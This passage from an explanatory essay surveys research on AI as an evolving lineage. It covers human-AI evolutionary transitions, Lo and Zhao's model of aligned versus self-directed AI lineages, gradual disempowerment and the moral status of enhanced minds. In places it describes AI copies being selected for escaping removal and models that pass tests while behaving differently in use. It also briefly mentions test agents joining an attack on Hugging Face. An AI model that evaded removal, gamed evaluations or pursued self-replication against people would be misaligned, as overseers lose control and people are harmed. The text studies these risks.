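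None of these signs would be conclusive alone. A criminal can start copies on stolen computers, as people have done with computer viruses for decades, and most of those viruses don't evolve because every copy is the same. Stronger evidence would be a second and third generation that differ from the first and that no person chose.

Rana and Singh propose that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models, and sign each version so that they can revoke it. An investigator who found an unknown copy could then compare it with its registered relatives, much as virologists use mutations to trace the spread of a virus. Selection for escape would already have begun if the copies that survived one round of removal had inherited changes that helped them survive the next.

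An earlier warning could come from systems that had never left their developer's servers. A company could compare how each new model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use. If the gap widened with each release while test scores kept improving, the company would be selecting models that were good at passing its tests, and would know less each time about the traits it was copying.

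## Humans and AI as a single evolving unit

Even if AI became a separate lineage, it might later join with humans to form a single evolving unit. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes how independent living things have sometimes become parts of a larger whole. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have since asked whether humans and AI could do the same.

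### How two microbes became one cell

In a major transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit, and selection acts on the larger unit. This is how genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies with a queen.

The complex cell is the most useful comparison for people and AI because its original partners were unrelated. All plants, animals and fungi descend from it. Quanta Magazine's *Meet the Eukaryote, the First Cell to Get Organized* (2024) notes that nobody knows for sure how it arose. A bacterium came to live inside a host cell and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. According to The Scientist, most researchers now think the host was an archaeon, a simple cell from a different branch of life than bacteria.

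The bacterium that became the mitochondrion could presumably have left its host at first and multiplied elsewhere. But human mitochondria keep only 37 genes, and a mitochondrion can have descendants only if the cell around it divides, so one that destroys its cell usually ends its own line. Mainz University's *Eukaryotic cell emerged as evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025) notes that no intermediate forms survive. Biologists therefore can't tell how long separation remained possible.

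### The argument from dependence

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other, selection could start to act on the two together. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists three mechanisms they see at work already:

- AI influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education.
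- People train AI, which then changes how they behave. In *Human-AI Coevolution* the example is a recommender system, which learns from users' choices and then shapes the next ones.
- People rely on AI for memory, decisions and coordination, and may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

If the partnership went far enough, people would provide reproduction and energy, while AI would handle the information.

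These mechanisms make it plausible that AI affects who has children, but the effect may be small. Neuroscience News reports that Rob Brooks, who also commented on evolvable AI, expects AI to change human reproduction much less than it changes culture and daily life.

Dependence alone is also not enough to make people and AI a single evolving unit. Farmers and wheat have relied on each other for thousands of years, but they reproduce separately, and a farmer can buy seed from a stranger. Particular AI systems would have to pass to the children of the people who used them.

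### Inheritance imposed from outside

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that outside circumstances could provide this inheritance before the partners evolve any means of their own. He calls this ecological scaffolding. In his example, microbes form mats at the surface of a pond, each anchored to a reed. When one mat collapses, cells from another drift over and start a new mat around the same reed. The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. They can reproduce as groups because of the spacing of the reeds, although the cells have evolved no way of doing so.

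Rainey's colleagues tested a version of this with two strains of bacteria, one that glowed red and one that glowed green. They put mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. In one treatment they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, and in the other they chose at random. The green strain grew faster, and after 35 rounds it had taken over every randomly chosen community. The communities selected for an equal mix still contained both strains.

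This is good evidence that selection among partnerships can outweigh competition within them. Based on mathematical models, Rainey also expects the partners to become dependent on each other, but the experiment doesn't show this. The experimenters eliminated half of the communities in every round. No society would accept selection that harsh, and with human generations of 25 years, 35 rounds would take 875 years.

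### Products that become lineages

The complex cell arose from two partners that already existed, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks whether humans and AI could also become a new individual. A transition is autogenic if a lineage produces the new component itself and then begins to inherit it as part of a larger unit.

Most things that lineages produce never become separate evolving populations. A duplicated gene may take on a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Tools and language have changed human evolution, but they last only as long as people keep using them.

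Transmissible cancers are Rainey's main exception. Dogs can catch one by mating, and Tasmanian devils catch another by biting each other. Tumour cells ordinarily descend from the patient's own cells and die with the patient, but those of a transmissible cancer descend from an animal that died long ago. They have passed from host to host ever since, gaining mutations and undergoing natural selection. An animal's body has therefore produced a separate lineage that lives at the expense of that animal's species.

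Outcomes other than hostility are possible. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited their group sometimes also helped it to reproduce. They seeded new groups, and so took on a role like that of eggs or sperm.

How a component spreads strongly affects whether its success depends on its host's. Mitochondria usually pass only from mother to child, so they do well when the family does. A transmissible cancer spreads between unrelated animals and can persist even if it kills its host, provided it reaches another one first. AI assistants now spread much more like the cancer. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within three years, and almost none of them got it from their parents. Competition between assistants therefore rewards whatever attracts and keeps users, whether or not it helps them raise families.

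### Three routes to a joint individual

Rainey's first route is a lasting AI infrastructure that everyone uses but does not reproduce. Its developers retrain it and keep the improvements, so it changes over time and affects which people do well. People go on having children, but the combination of people and AI has no offspring. According to an earlier draft of Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, a system that merely lasts can dominate its surroundings, but only reproduction lets selection build up traits of the whole over many generations. A single worldwide system would also have no competitors, so selection could not favor one system over another.

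Rainey places this route largely outside full Darwinian individuality, except for a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. He and Hochberg seemed to make a broader claim in 2025, when they asked readers to consider a system "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Some biologists might still defend the broader claim, since simulations have suggested that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

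The second route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. The dispute over evolvable AI is about whether this could happen soon. If it did, people and AI could become partners as the two microbes did, provided each left more descendants with the other's help. Their interests could also conflict, so the partnership would need ways to punish or avoid partners that cheated. The partnership would meet the conditions for a new individual only if particular human and AI lines stayed together over generations.

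On the third route, parents pass AI systems to their children. This requires only a dependable rule that gives each child a system derived from the parents' own. The AI need not enter the body or the genome, or copy itself. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Unlike a brain implant, a copied assistant would contain what the mother's assistant had learned.

Some human traditions seem to pass this test already. Amish children learn their parents' language and religion, mostly keep both, and have large families of their own. Rainey says in his draft that language does not create a new individual, partly because it has no evolutionary interests apart from those of humans. But an AI assistant that parents could copy only to their own children would have no separate interests either. In 2023 he distinguished AI from older tools such as hammers because AI learns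 and responds to its user in real time. That might make people's dependence on AI grow faster, but it doesn't explain why inherited AI would create a new individual when an inherited religion does not.

### Three generations of inherited assistants

Under a hypothetical law, parents would have to copy the mother's AI assistant, with everything it had learned, onto a new device for each child. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria. If both parents passed on their assistants, the two might compete inside the child's device and harm the child.

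Imagine 200 mothers who all started with the same product. Half of the assistants have learned to get their owners out to meet people and to arrange help with childcare. The other half have learned to keep their owners company at home. This is the variation. Each daughter's copy starts with the habits of her mother's, which is the inheritance. Suppose the mothers with outgoing assistants have 1.2 daughters on average and the others have 1.0, which provides differential reproduction. After n generations, the odds in favour of the outgoing type are

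1.2^n to 1.

After three generations, about 173 women have outgoing assistants and 100 have the other type. The table shows the outgoing type's share, first if every daughter keeps the assistant she inherits, and then if half the daughters in each generation replace it with a new one.

| Generation | Nobody switches | Half switch, and new assistants are equally of both types | Half switch, and all new assistants are the stay-at-home type |
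|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mothers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Daughters | 54.5% | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Granddaughters | 59.0% | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| Great-granddaughters | 63.3% | 53.9% | 9.0% |

If every daughter kept the type of assistant she inherited, the outgoing type would reach 86 per cent after ten generations, or about 250 years. If half of the daughters switched to a random assistant, it would never exceed about 54.5 per cent. If the market sold only stay-at-home assistants, the outgoing type would nearly disappear, even though its owners would still have more daughters. It would survive in that market only if fewer than one daughter in six switched.

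So far, selection has acted only on the assistants. For it to favour the pair, how many children people had would have to depend on how well they and their assistants suited each other. An outgoing assistant might help a sociable woman and exhaust a shy one. Her daughter would inherit the assistant and perhaps some of her temperament, so well-matched pairs would tend to produce more well-matched pairs. The match would weaken with each generation, because the daughter would get half of her genes from a father who did not pass on his assistant.

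### Updates from the company

A central update could end the inheritance even if no family switched assistants. If the provider replaced every assistant with the same new version, the differences between families' assistants would disappear at once. Some inheritance would survive if the provider kept each family's stored memories, but the new model might use them very differently. A provider that updated its assistants twice a year would do so fifty times before a newborn girl turned twenty-five.

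Similarly, Rainey says that people and the microbes that live in and on their bodies would evolve as one unit if babies got microbes only from their mothers and no others arrived later. In practice, people pick up microbes throughout their lives. Switching providers and installing updates would have the same effect on inherited AI.

A government could forbid both, but the law would have to block even security fixes, or at least require companies to preserve each family's differences. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group might also alter what parents passed on for its own ends. A government that decided which assistants children could inherit would be practising breeder selection on the AI, and indirectly on the families.

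Children already inherit phones, apps and subscriptions from their parents, as Rainey notes, but they can replace them whenever they like. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that Rainey's latest paper only sets out how biologists could recognise a human–AI individual and does not predict one. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that published his 2023 paper, likewise places his proposal in a "more speculative" line of research. Researchers will discuss the idea at a workshop in Plön, Germany, in November 2026.

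### One unit of selection, or one mind

Something can evolve as a single individual without having a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, supplements Rainey and Hochberg's theory and says explicitly that this is not a criticism of it. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, ranging from a tool that people can put down without changing how they think to a system in which a person and an AI share one lasting, revisable memory of events. A satnav, for example, may become indispensable without becoming part of its user's mind. Shi considers the highest level "not established" for any present system.

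Either kind of integration can occur without the other. An ant colony reproduces as a unit without being a single mind in Shi's sense. A woman might share every memory with her AI, but if her children started with a different system, she and her AI would have no joint descendants.

### Who would be in charge

The parts of a new individual lose much of their independence. Most cells in a human body have no chance of leaving descendants of their own, and those that start multiplying independently cause cancer. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the bacterium's position, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not help them, because selection on the pair would favour whatever arrangement left more descendants.

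Hochberg is less worried, calling such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole may still be bad for its parts. Unlike bacteria, which presumably had no plans to give up, people would lose decisions they care about making.

Rainey also describes a way this could happen at work, without any change in how people have children. Businesses compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. Suppose a chain of clinics stored its procedures, staff training and management decisions in one AI system. Each new clinic would start with a copy of that system and hire local people to work with it, and the most profitable clinics would pay for the most new ones. Staff who kept overruling the AI might lose their jobs, so compliant people would fill the clinics within a few years.

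Franchises already do something similar with manuals, but manuals provide no way to check whether anyone follows them. Using AI this way seems a likelier threat to autonomy than inherited assistants, because it needs no new law and can spread as quickly as companies hire. It is also easier to escape. A mitochondrion cannot leave its cell, but employees can resign, join a union or vote for limits on how companies use AI.

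### Whether rival groups could diverge

People and AI might form several units instead of one. Bownds reads Rainey and Hochberg as suggesting that competition between cultures could become faster competition between combinations of culture and AI. The introduction to the 2023 journal issue describes a related theory by Andersson and Czárán, in which a closed group of humans and its distinctive culture formed a kind of organism at least half a million years ago.

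Rainey himself doubts that human groups could become units of selection in this way. The groups would need rules against marrying out or moving between groups, and he thinks individuals would gain so much by breaking these rules that only harsh enforcement from outside could maintain them. The clinics would not separate people into lineages either, because their staff could work for a rival and marry whomever they liked.

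A religious community with its own AI might come closer if it gave every child a system descended from the founders' and discouraged marriage to outsiders. If 1 per cent of its children still had a parent from outside, as in the earlier calculation for Silver's enhanced class, the community would stay genetically close to its neighbours. But if each child received only the mother's AI, the two groups' systems would never mix, however many couples intermarried. The AI lines could then grow steadily further apart while the people remained one population.

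## A model of when humans and AI can coexist

Even if AI lineages evolved separately from people, they might still need people to repair and supply them. Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly for this reason. Lo and Zhao (2026) examine his idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They conclude that AI's dependence on people can lead it to help people, but only if people direct their support to the systems that help.

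### Helping people at a cost

Lo and Zhao define an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a set of instances that share a heritable policy, such as a family of models built with the same training recipe. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year.

In each generation, an instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance spends all of them on copying itself. These terms describe only behaviour, so an instance that helped people by accident would still count as aligned. Each lineage inherits a tendency to help, which sets the share of its instances that are aligned.

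All instances in a lineage can fail at once because they share weights, data and infrastructure. The cause might be a fault in the model, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown. People may then restore some instances. Targeting accuracy measures how reliably people restore aligned instances rather than self-directed ones. Autonomy is the lineage's ability to recover without people.

### Why shared benefits are not enough

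If aligned instances made people richer, and people spent the extra money on data centres that every AI lineage could use, the lineages that did nothing to help would gain as much as those that did the work. If an aligned lineage multiplied by 1.5 in each ordinary generation and a self-directed one by 2, the self-directed lineage would be 13 times as large after nine generations. Human prosperity might speed up both, but it would not change that ratio. A failure would not change it either if people restored both lineages at the same rate.

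People can change the outcome by favouring aligned instances, which they could reward in ordinary times with data, hardware or money. If the extra reward for helping makes up for what an instance loses by helping, selection favours lineages that always help. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness corresponds here to how accurately people direct rewards to aligned instances. Such rewards could therefore substitute for the kinship that Hendrycks expected to be missing between humans and advanced AI.

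More surprisingly, selection in the model can favour some help even if people offer no rewards in ordinary times, because helping insures against a shared failure.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and are not Lo and Zhao's own. In nine periods out of ten, aligned instances multiply by 1.5 and self-directed ones by 2. In the tenth, a failure stops every instance, and people restore 80 per cent of the aligned instances and 10 per cent of the self-directed ones. If a share f of a lineage is aligned, its average growth per period, measured in natural logarithms, is

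0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(0.1 + 0.7f).

A lineage's growth multiplies from period to period, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth eventually outgrows the others. A share of about 0.27 gives the highest average. The table follows the descendants of one instance through nine ordinary periods and one failure, treating averages as exact.

| Aligned share | Instances before the failure | Instances after it |
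|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 | 51 |
| 27% | 272 | 79 |
| 50% | 154 | 69 |
| 100% | 38 | 31 |

Averaged over good and bad periods, a self-directed instance leaves more copies than an aligned one, 1.81 compared with 1.43. The wholly self-directed lineage still falls behind, because every failure removes 90 per cent of it at once. The mixed lineage grows more slowly in ordinary periods but loses less in each failure. After a hundred periods with ten failures, it would outnumber the wholly self-directed lineage by about 75 to 1, even if the instances had no gratitude or foresight.

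If people instead restored 60 per cent of aligned instances and 40 per cent of self-directed ones, the best share of aligned instances would be zero. A wholly self-directed lineage would have 205 instances after the failure, while one that was 27 per cent aligned would have only 124. People would still favour aligned instances, but not by enough to offset the disadvantage of helping.

### The two thresholds

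When people restore instances but offer no other rewards, the best aligned share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1).

The best share is zero if the result is below zero, and one if it is above one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and c is the fraction of its growth that an aligned instance gives up. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's own ability to recover with the help people can give. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The others subtract the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake and the recovery the lineage can manage alone.

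In the worked example, p is 0.1, c is 0.25 and s is 0.89. Selection favours some alignment only if people's targeting is more than 76 per cent accurate, so restoration rates of 60 and 40 per cent fail.

The required accuracy rises as failures become rarer. Lo and Zhao consider a lineage that fails on average once in 50 generations and gives up 10 per cent of its growth by helping. People would need about 86 per cent accuracy to favour any alignment, and even perfect accuracy would support an aligned share of only 20 per cent.

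Targeting also works only while the lineage's autonomy is limited. In the same case, even perfect targeting stops working once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, so people would lose this influence long before AI became fully independent of them.

### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could use resources for its own recovery instead of for helping people. In the worked example, giving up 1 per cent of growth to help people adds 2.8 percentage points of restoration. If giving up the same growth for spare chips and backup power added 3 points, selection would favour lineages that did that and stopped helping people altogether. Lo and Zhao find that this switch is abrupt, with no intermediate mix of the two.

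Growth alone can have the same effect. Suppose people can provide only a fixed amount of restoration, and a lineage that fails once in 50 generations can restore itself only 1 per cent as well as people can. Once the lineage has grown about twentyfold, each instance gets so little human help that the incentive to be aligned is gone, even though the lineage's technology has not improved. If the lineage cannot keep growing without people, later failures may shrink it and bring the incentive back, as happened in one of the simulations.

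How serious this is depends on the kind of help. Engineers have to repair damaged servers one at a time, so more servers mean a longer wait. But a software patch can repair every copy at once, so adding copies doesn't reduce the human help each one gets.

Targeting can also fail because checking AI takes effort and everyone benefits from the result. In the model, some people inherit a habit of directing their help carefully, while others help any AI instance. If both groups benefit equally from better AI behaviour, the careful people have fewer descendants because only they spend effort on checking. They eventually die out, and AI loses its incentive to help anyone. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, the habit can survive, but usually only if enough people have it at the start.

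Although an inherited habit of checking AI is implausible and would take many human generations to evolve, the problem could arise immediately among people who choose freely whether to check. Suppose each of 100 hospitals could spend $1 million on checking an AI supplier, and each check saved every hospital $50,000. A check would save $5 million in total, but the hospital that paid for it would lose $950,000. A government could solve this by taxing all the hospitals to pay for inspectors, but the people in the model don't have that option.

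### Whether the help is enough

An aligned share above zero may still be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d],

where g is its growth without AI, b is the benefit from aligned instances and d is the harm from self-directed ones. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI instances become more numerous relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, people need an aligned share above d/(b + d). If the harm were half as large as the benefit, they would need more than a third, and the worked example's 27 per cent would fall short.

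If AI can recover from failures alone, and would outgrow people without their help, the human population falls towards zero. If AI cannot recover without people, human decline also means fewer repairs, so the next failures shrink the AI population. It then does less harm, and people can recover. AI that depends completely on people therefore cannot drive them to extinction in this model, even if it does not help them enough.

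Chance can decide the outcome in between. Two simulations had identical settings and differed only in when shared failures happened. With five failures in the first human generation, AI grew slowly enough for people to increase their numbers and their capacity for repairs, and the aligned share passed the required level. With only one, AI multiplied too quickly and people declined towards zero. Unreliable AI can therefore be better for people than reliable AI in this model. The aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations.

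Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 random combinations of settings in which AI had no way to restore itself. The aligned share was high enough in only 2.4 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, so this figure is not the chance of survival. When they made more favourable assumptions about four of the settings at once, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent.

Rewards in ordinary times raised the figure from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent when they were worth 20 per cent of an instance's normal growth. They also have an advantage over restoration, because people can offer them without waiting for a disaster.

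The model also suggests that people can favour real helpfulness by restricting which AI systems may multiply. However, it suggests that badly judged penalties may encourage pretence or evasion, and that the helpfulness can fade once the restrictions end.

### How far to trust the model

The paper is a preprint from 18 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model and to derive some of the results. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

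In the model, AI lineages pass on their behaviour and natural selection acts on it, although biologists and philosophers dispute whether AI evolves in this sense. Selection is also slow. In simulations that began when people lifted restrictions on AI, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach the share that selection favoured. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, during which laws and technology would surely change.

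The insurance argument also works only if instances of the same lineage act independently. If they all acted alike, a lineage could not hedge, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. In the worked example it would favour none, which leaves 51 survivors compared with 31 for full alignment. Copies of a model often behave alike, although many of the agents in OpenAI's July test did not join the attack on Hugging Face.

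The model's account of human growth is its weakest part. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI increases the human population and self-directed AI reduces it, but they do not explain how. People in rich countries usually have fewer children, so AI that made everyone richer might reduce population growth. The extinction result also depends on self-directed AI doing enough harm. If the most harm it could do were smaller than natural population growth, people would survive even without aligned AI.

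The argument about shared benefits is much stronger because it doesn't depend on any of these numbers. An AI lineage that uses resources to help people gains no advantage over competing lineages from a benefit that they receive too.

### When whole societies stop needing people

People may also come to depend on AI. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who stay able to live without AI have 30 per cent fewer children in ordinary times, but are the only people who have children in a generation when AI fails. The more reliable AI was, the fewer people would keep this ability. If AI failed in one human generation out of ten, selection would favour a population in which a third of people kept it. If AI failed in one generation out of a hundred, only about 3 per cent would.

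They liken this to an earlier verbal argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, so workers have had money to spend on what they want. States needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a harmful ideology could do only limited damage before it ran out of followers.

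If AI did the work, provided the tax revenue and spread the ideas, these protections would weaken, even if no AI system tried to seize power. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less money and bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI might outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

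The formal model helps show when dependence protects people. A state that educates its own citizens gets most of the benefit itself, so its need for skilled workers gives it a reason to pay for schools. But a company that keeps its staff instead of buying AI bears the whole cost of their wages, while many other companies, including its rivals, benefit when the staff spend them. Companies as a group may need customers with money, but that would not stop each of them from replacing its workers.

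*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, uses oil-rich states as a comparison. Their governments get most of their revenue from oil, so they have less reason to serve their citizens. The paper also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and services. Citizens there have incomes but little political power, so they are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

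### Who would lose power

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that wages are not the only source of income. Owners of capital could live on its returns, as in Hanson's forecast, and governments could tax AI to support everyone else. Most people might lose influence, but the leaders of a few states and companies would have the means and a strong motive to keep theirs. The post concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. The author guesses that if AI were aligned, all humans losing power would be about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

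Commenters on the post doubted, as Bostrom did, that people could rely on keeping their property, and pointed out that someone who cannot earn wages may starve if they lose their savings. One observed that the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say over it. Another objected that British kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. One king was executed after a civil war, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew another.

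The commenters also disputed whether wealth protects people from cultural change. Consumers choose what to watch and read, but culture shapes what they want. A rich person could keep all their money and still come to believe that AI should inherit the future. According to *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post defending the original argument, readers often accept that AI may make human labour less valuable but avoid the implications for states and culture.

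In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, form movements and fight over it. They may even react before AI can replace them, as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

This is a good reason to doubt a slow decline without opposition, but it does not show that the opposition would win. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance depends on people still being useful. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People would be most likely to succeed if they acted while companies and governments still needed them.

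### If some people were enhanced

Lo and Zhao treat humanity as one population and do not consider that power might end up with a small group of people, some of whom might be enhanced. In their model, enhanced people who judged AI more accurately would give it a stronger incentive to help. In the worked example, raising targeting accuracy from 60 to 89 per cent raises the best aligned share from zero to 27 per cent. Perfect accuracy would raise it only to 40 per cent, so better judgement could not make up for rare failures or for AI having to give up a lot to help.

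It would also matter whom the AI helped. If enhanced people made all the decisions about restoration and rewarded only services to themselves, an AI lineage that served them alone would receive as much support as one that served everyone. It would probably also need fewer resources, so it would spread. AI would still depend on humans, but that dependence would do little to protect ordinary people.

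Enhanced people with AI might also need ordinary people less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If a few enhanced engineers and their AI systems could run a power company, its other staff would lose their bargaining power even though the AI still needed the engineers. Unlike Bernal's scientists, enhanced people with AI assistants might not need recruits from the general population, because they could train their own children.

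As long as enhanced people needed unenhanced people, the unenhanced could apply the same principle to them. A city might give hospital contracts and research funds to enhanced doctors who treated everyone, and refuse them to those who treated only one another. If it supported all of them equally, those who ignored the public would avoid the work of helping and lose nothing. This method would fail if the city could not tell which doctors were helping, or if the doctors could do without its money. Enhanced people might also help their parents, friends and neighbours because they cared about them, a motive missing from a model in which lineages compete only to multiply.

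## Moral status when some minds far exceed others

Ordinary people without bargaining power would depend on enhanced people or machines recognising duties towards them. Philosophers discuss such duties in terms of moral status, which is the degree to which a being's interests count for its own sake, together with the protections others owe it. Most people think a horse has some moral status and a person has more. Philosophers disagree about whether an enhanced human or a machine could have more than an ordinary person.

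### Buchanan's threshold

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement could produce more able people but probably not beings with a higher moral status. He starts from what he calls the moral equality assumption, that everyone who has the characteristics that make someone a person has the same moral status. On the view he prefers, which derives from Kant, what matters is being able to give reasons, respond to them and answer for one's conduct. This ability is a threshold, so having more of it than other people does not raise a person's moral status. Even if a judge reasons far better than the shoplifter in front of her, nobody may kill the shoplifter for the judge's benefit.

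He later added that crossing the threshold changes how others must treat someone. Once a person can respond to reasons, others must reason with them and may coerce or blame them only under certain conditions. He found it hard to see how being even better at responding to reasons could create new duties of similar importance.

The philosopher David DeGrazia replied that beings below the threshold can also be accountable to a small degree, like a well-trained dog that comes when called and doesn't bite friends of the family. He imagined a population in 2145 who each speak ten or twelve languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it and hardly ever suffer from weakness of will. To them, ordinary people would be "haphazard moral agents". He thought they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals.

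The comparison with dogs seems weak. A dog can learn a rule, but unlike even a very unreliable person, it can't ask what the rule is for or object that it is unfair. DeGrazia conceded in his reply to critics, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), that Buchanan had made "a decent case" about dogs.

### Could anything outrank a person?

A post-person is a hypothetical being with a higher moral status than a human person. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues roughly as follows that such beings could exist:

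1. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more.
2. Differences in mental capacity explain these differences in status.
3. Practical reasoning can always improve, whereas someone could in principle know everything there is to know about English.
4. The small range of minds we know already contains several levels of status, so the unlimited range above us probably contains at least one more.

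Agar accepts that persons have equal moral status, but thinks the threshold for that status might work like the thresholds in a language school. The intermediate class treats students of different abilities alike, but a student who improves enough moves to the advanced class. He argues that we can't describe the kind of reasoning that would qualify a being for a higher status than ours, because we would have to be capable of it to understand it properly. He thinks we should defer to more intelligent minds on the question, as he defers to mathematicians when they tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

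The argument for a higher moral status is weaker than Agar thinks. The step from rocks to sheep adds feeling, and the step from sheep to persons adds reasoning about what to do. Among persons, having much more of an ability has never raised anyone's status. The pattern therefore suggests a higher status for beings with some new and morally important capacity, but it offers little evidence about beings who are merely much cleverer. It also rests on only two steps, and persons drew up the ranking that puts them at the top.

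McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects that Buchanan is right about enhancements that only strengthen existing abilities, but thinks that enhancement might also produce new ones. Enhanced beings might have a kind of free will that people wrongly believe they already have. They might also experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan says these speculations prove nothing. The second ability would make someone a better moral agent, but it is unclear why it should give them a higher moral status.

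McMahan's examples also weaken Agar's claim that such capacities must be indescribable, since people can describe a bat's sonar without having it. Deferring to post-persons would be riskier than deferring to mathematicians, because post-persons would be judging their own moral status and would benefit from the answer.

### What higher status would permit

McMahan uses numbers to show what a difference in status could mean. Most people think it could be right to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to prevent a very large number of murders. Suppose the minimum is 1,000. If post-persons had higher status, saving 900 of them might be enough to justify killing one of us, while killing one of them might be justified only if it saved 2,000 of us. Such emergencies are so rare that this difference alone would hardly affect anyone's life.

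Agar fears that ordinary people would also become vulnerable to "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing them would bring post-persons a large benefit. Researchers are not allowed to perform lethal experiments on one person to cure another, but they perform them on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for people. If ordinary people are protected only because no one has higher moral status, the arrival of post-persons would remove that protection. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat everyone exactly as they deserved, so he thinks the wrong would be creating post-persons in the first place, because we have no duty to create beings whose needs would take precedence over ours.

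The monkeys in Agar's evidence rank below persons, but they also lack the kind of reasoning that Buchanan thinks makes a person. Every animal that we sacrifice in this way seems to differ from us in both respects, so the examples can't show which difference matters. Agar's explanation also implies that if post-persons had been living in a distant galaxy all along, ordinary people would never have had full protection, even though nothing about them was different. It seems more natural to think that people's own characteristics protect them, in which case the arrival of post-persons would not change what others may do to them.

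Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but questions whether creating them would be wrong. Monkeys may be worse off because people exist, but people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons would never mistreat anyone. Post-persons might also have a duty to compensate those they harmed.

Douglas also imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world of animals. The animals would be worse off, but adding persons would not obviously be wrong, because many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Post-persons might have even better lives. Similarly, *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons.

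These objections show that harm to ordinary people may not settle whether post-persons should be created. But Douglas's observer has nothing to lose, whereas ordinary people would be creating beings that might be entitled to sacrifice them. They could reasonably refuse, even if creating post-persons would mean the world contained more good lives. The case for refusing is stronger if some people want to become post-persons themselves, because they would gain protection while their neighbours lost it.

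### More at stake without higher status

DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up the idea of levels of moral status. On his view, all sentient beings have equal status, and differences in treatment come from differences in what they have at stake. If a lifeboat carrying four people and a dog will sink unless one of them goes overboard, the dog should go, because it loses less by dying.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan instead gives interests more weight if the being that has them has higher status. Put simply,

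strength of claim = moral status × size of the interest.

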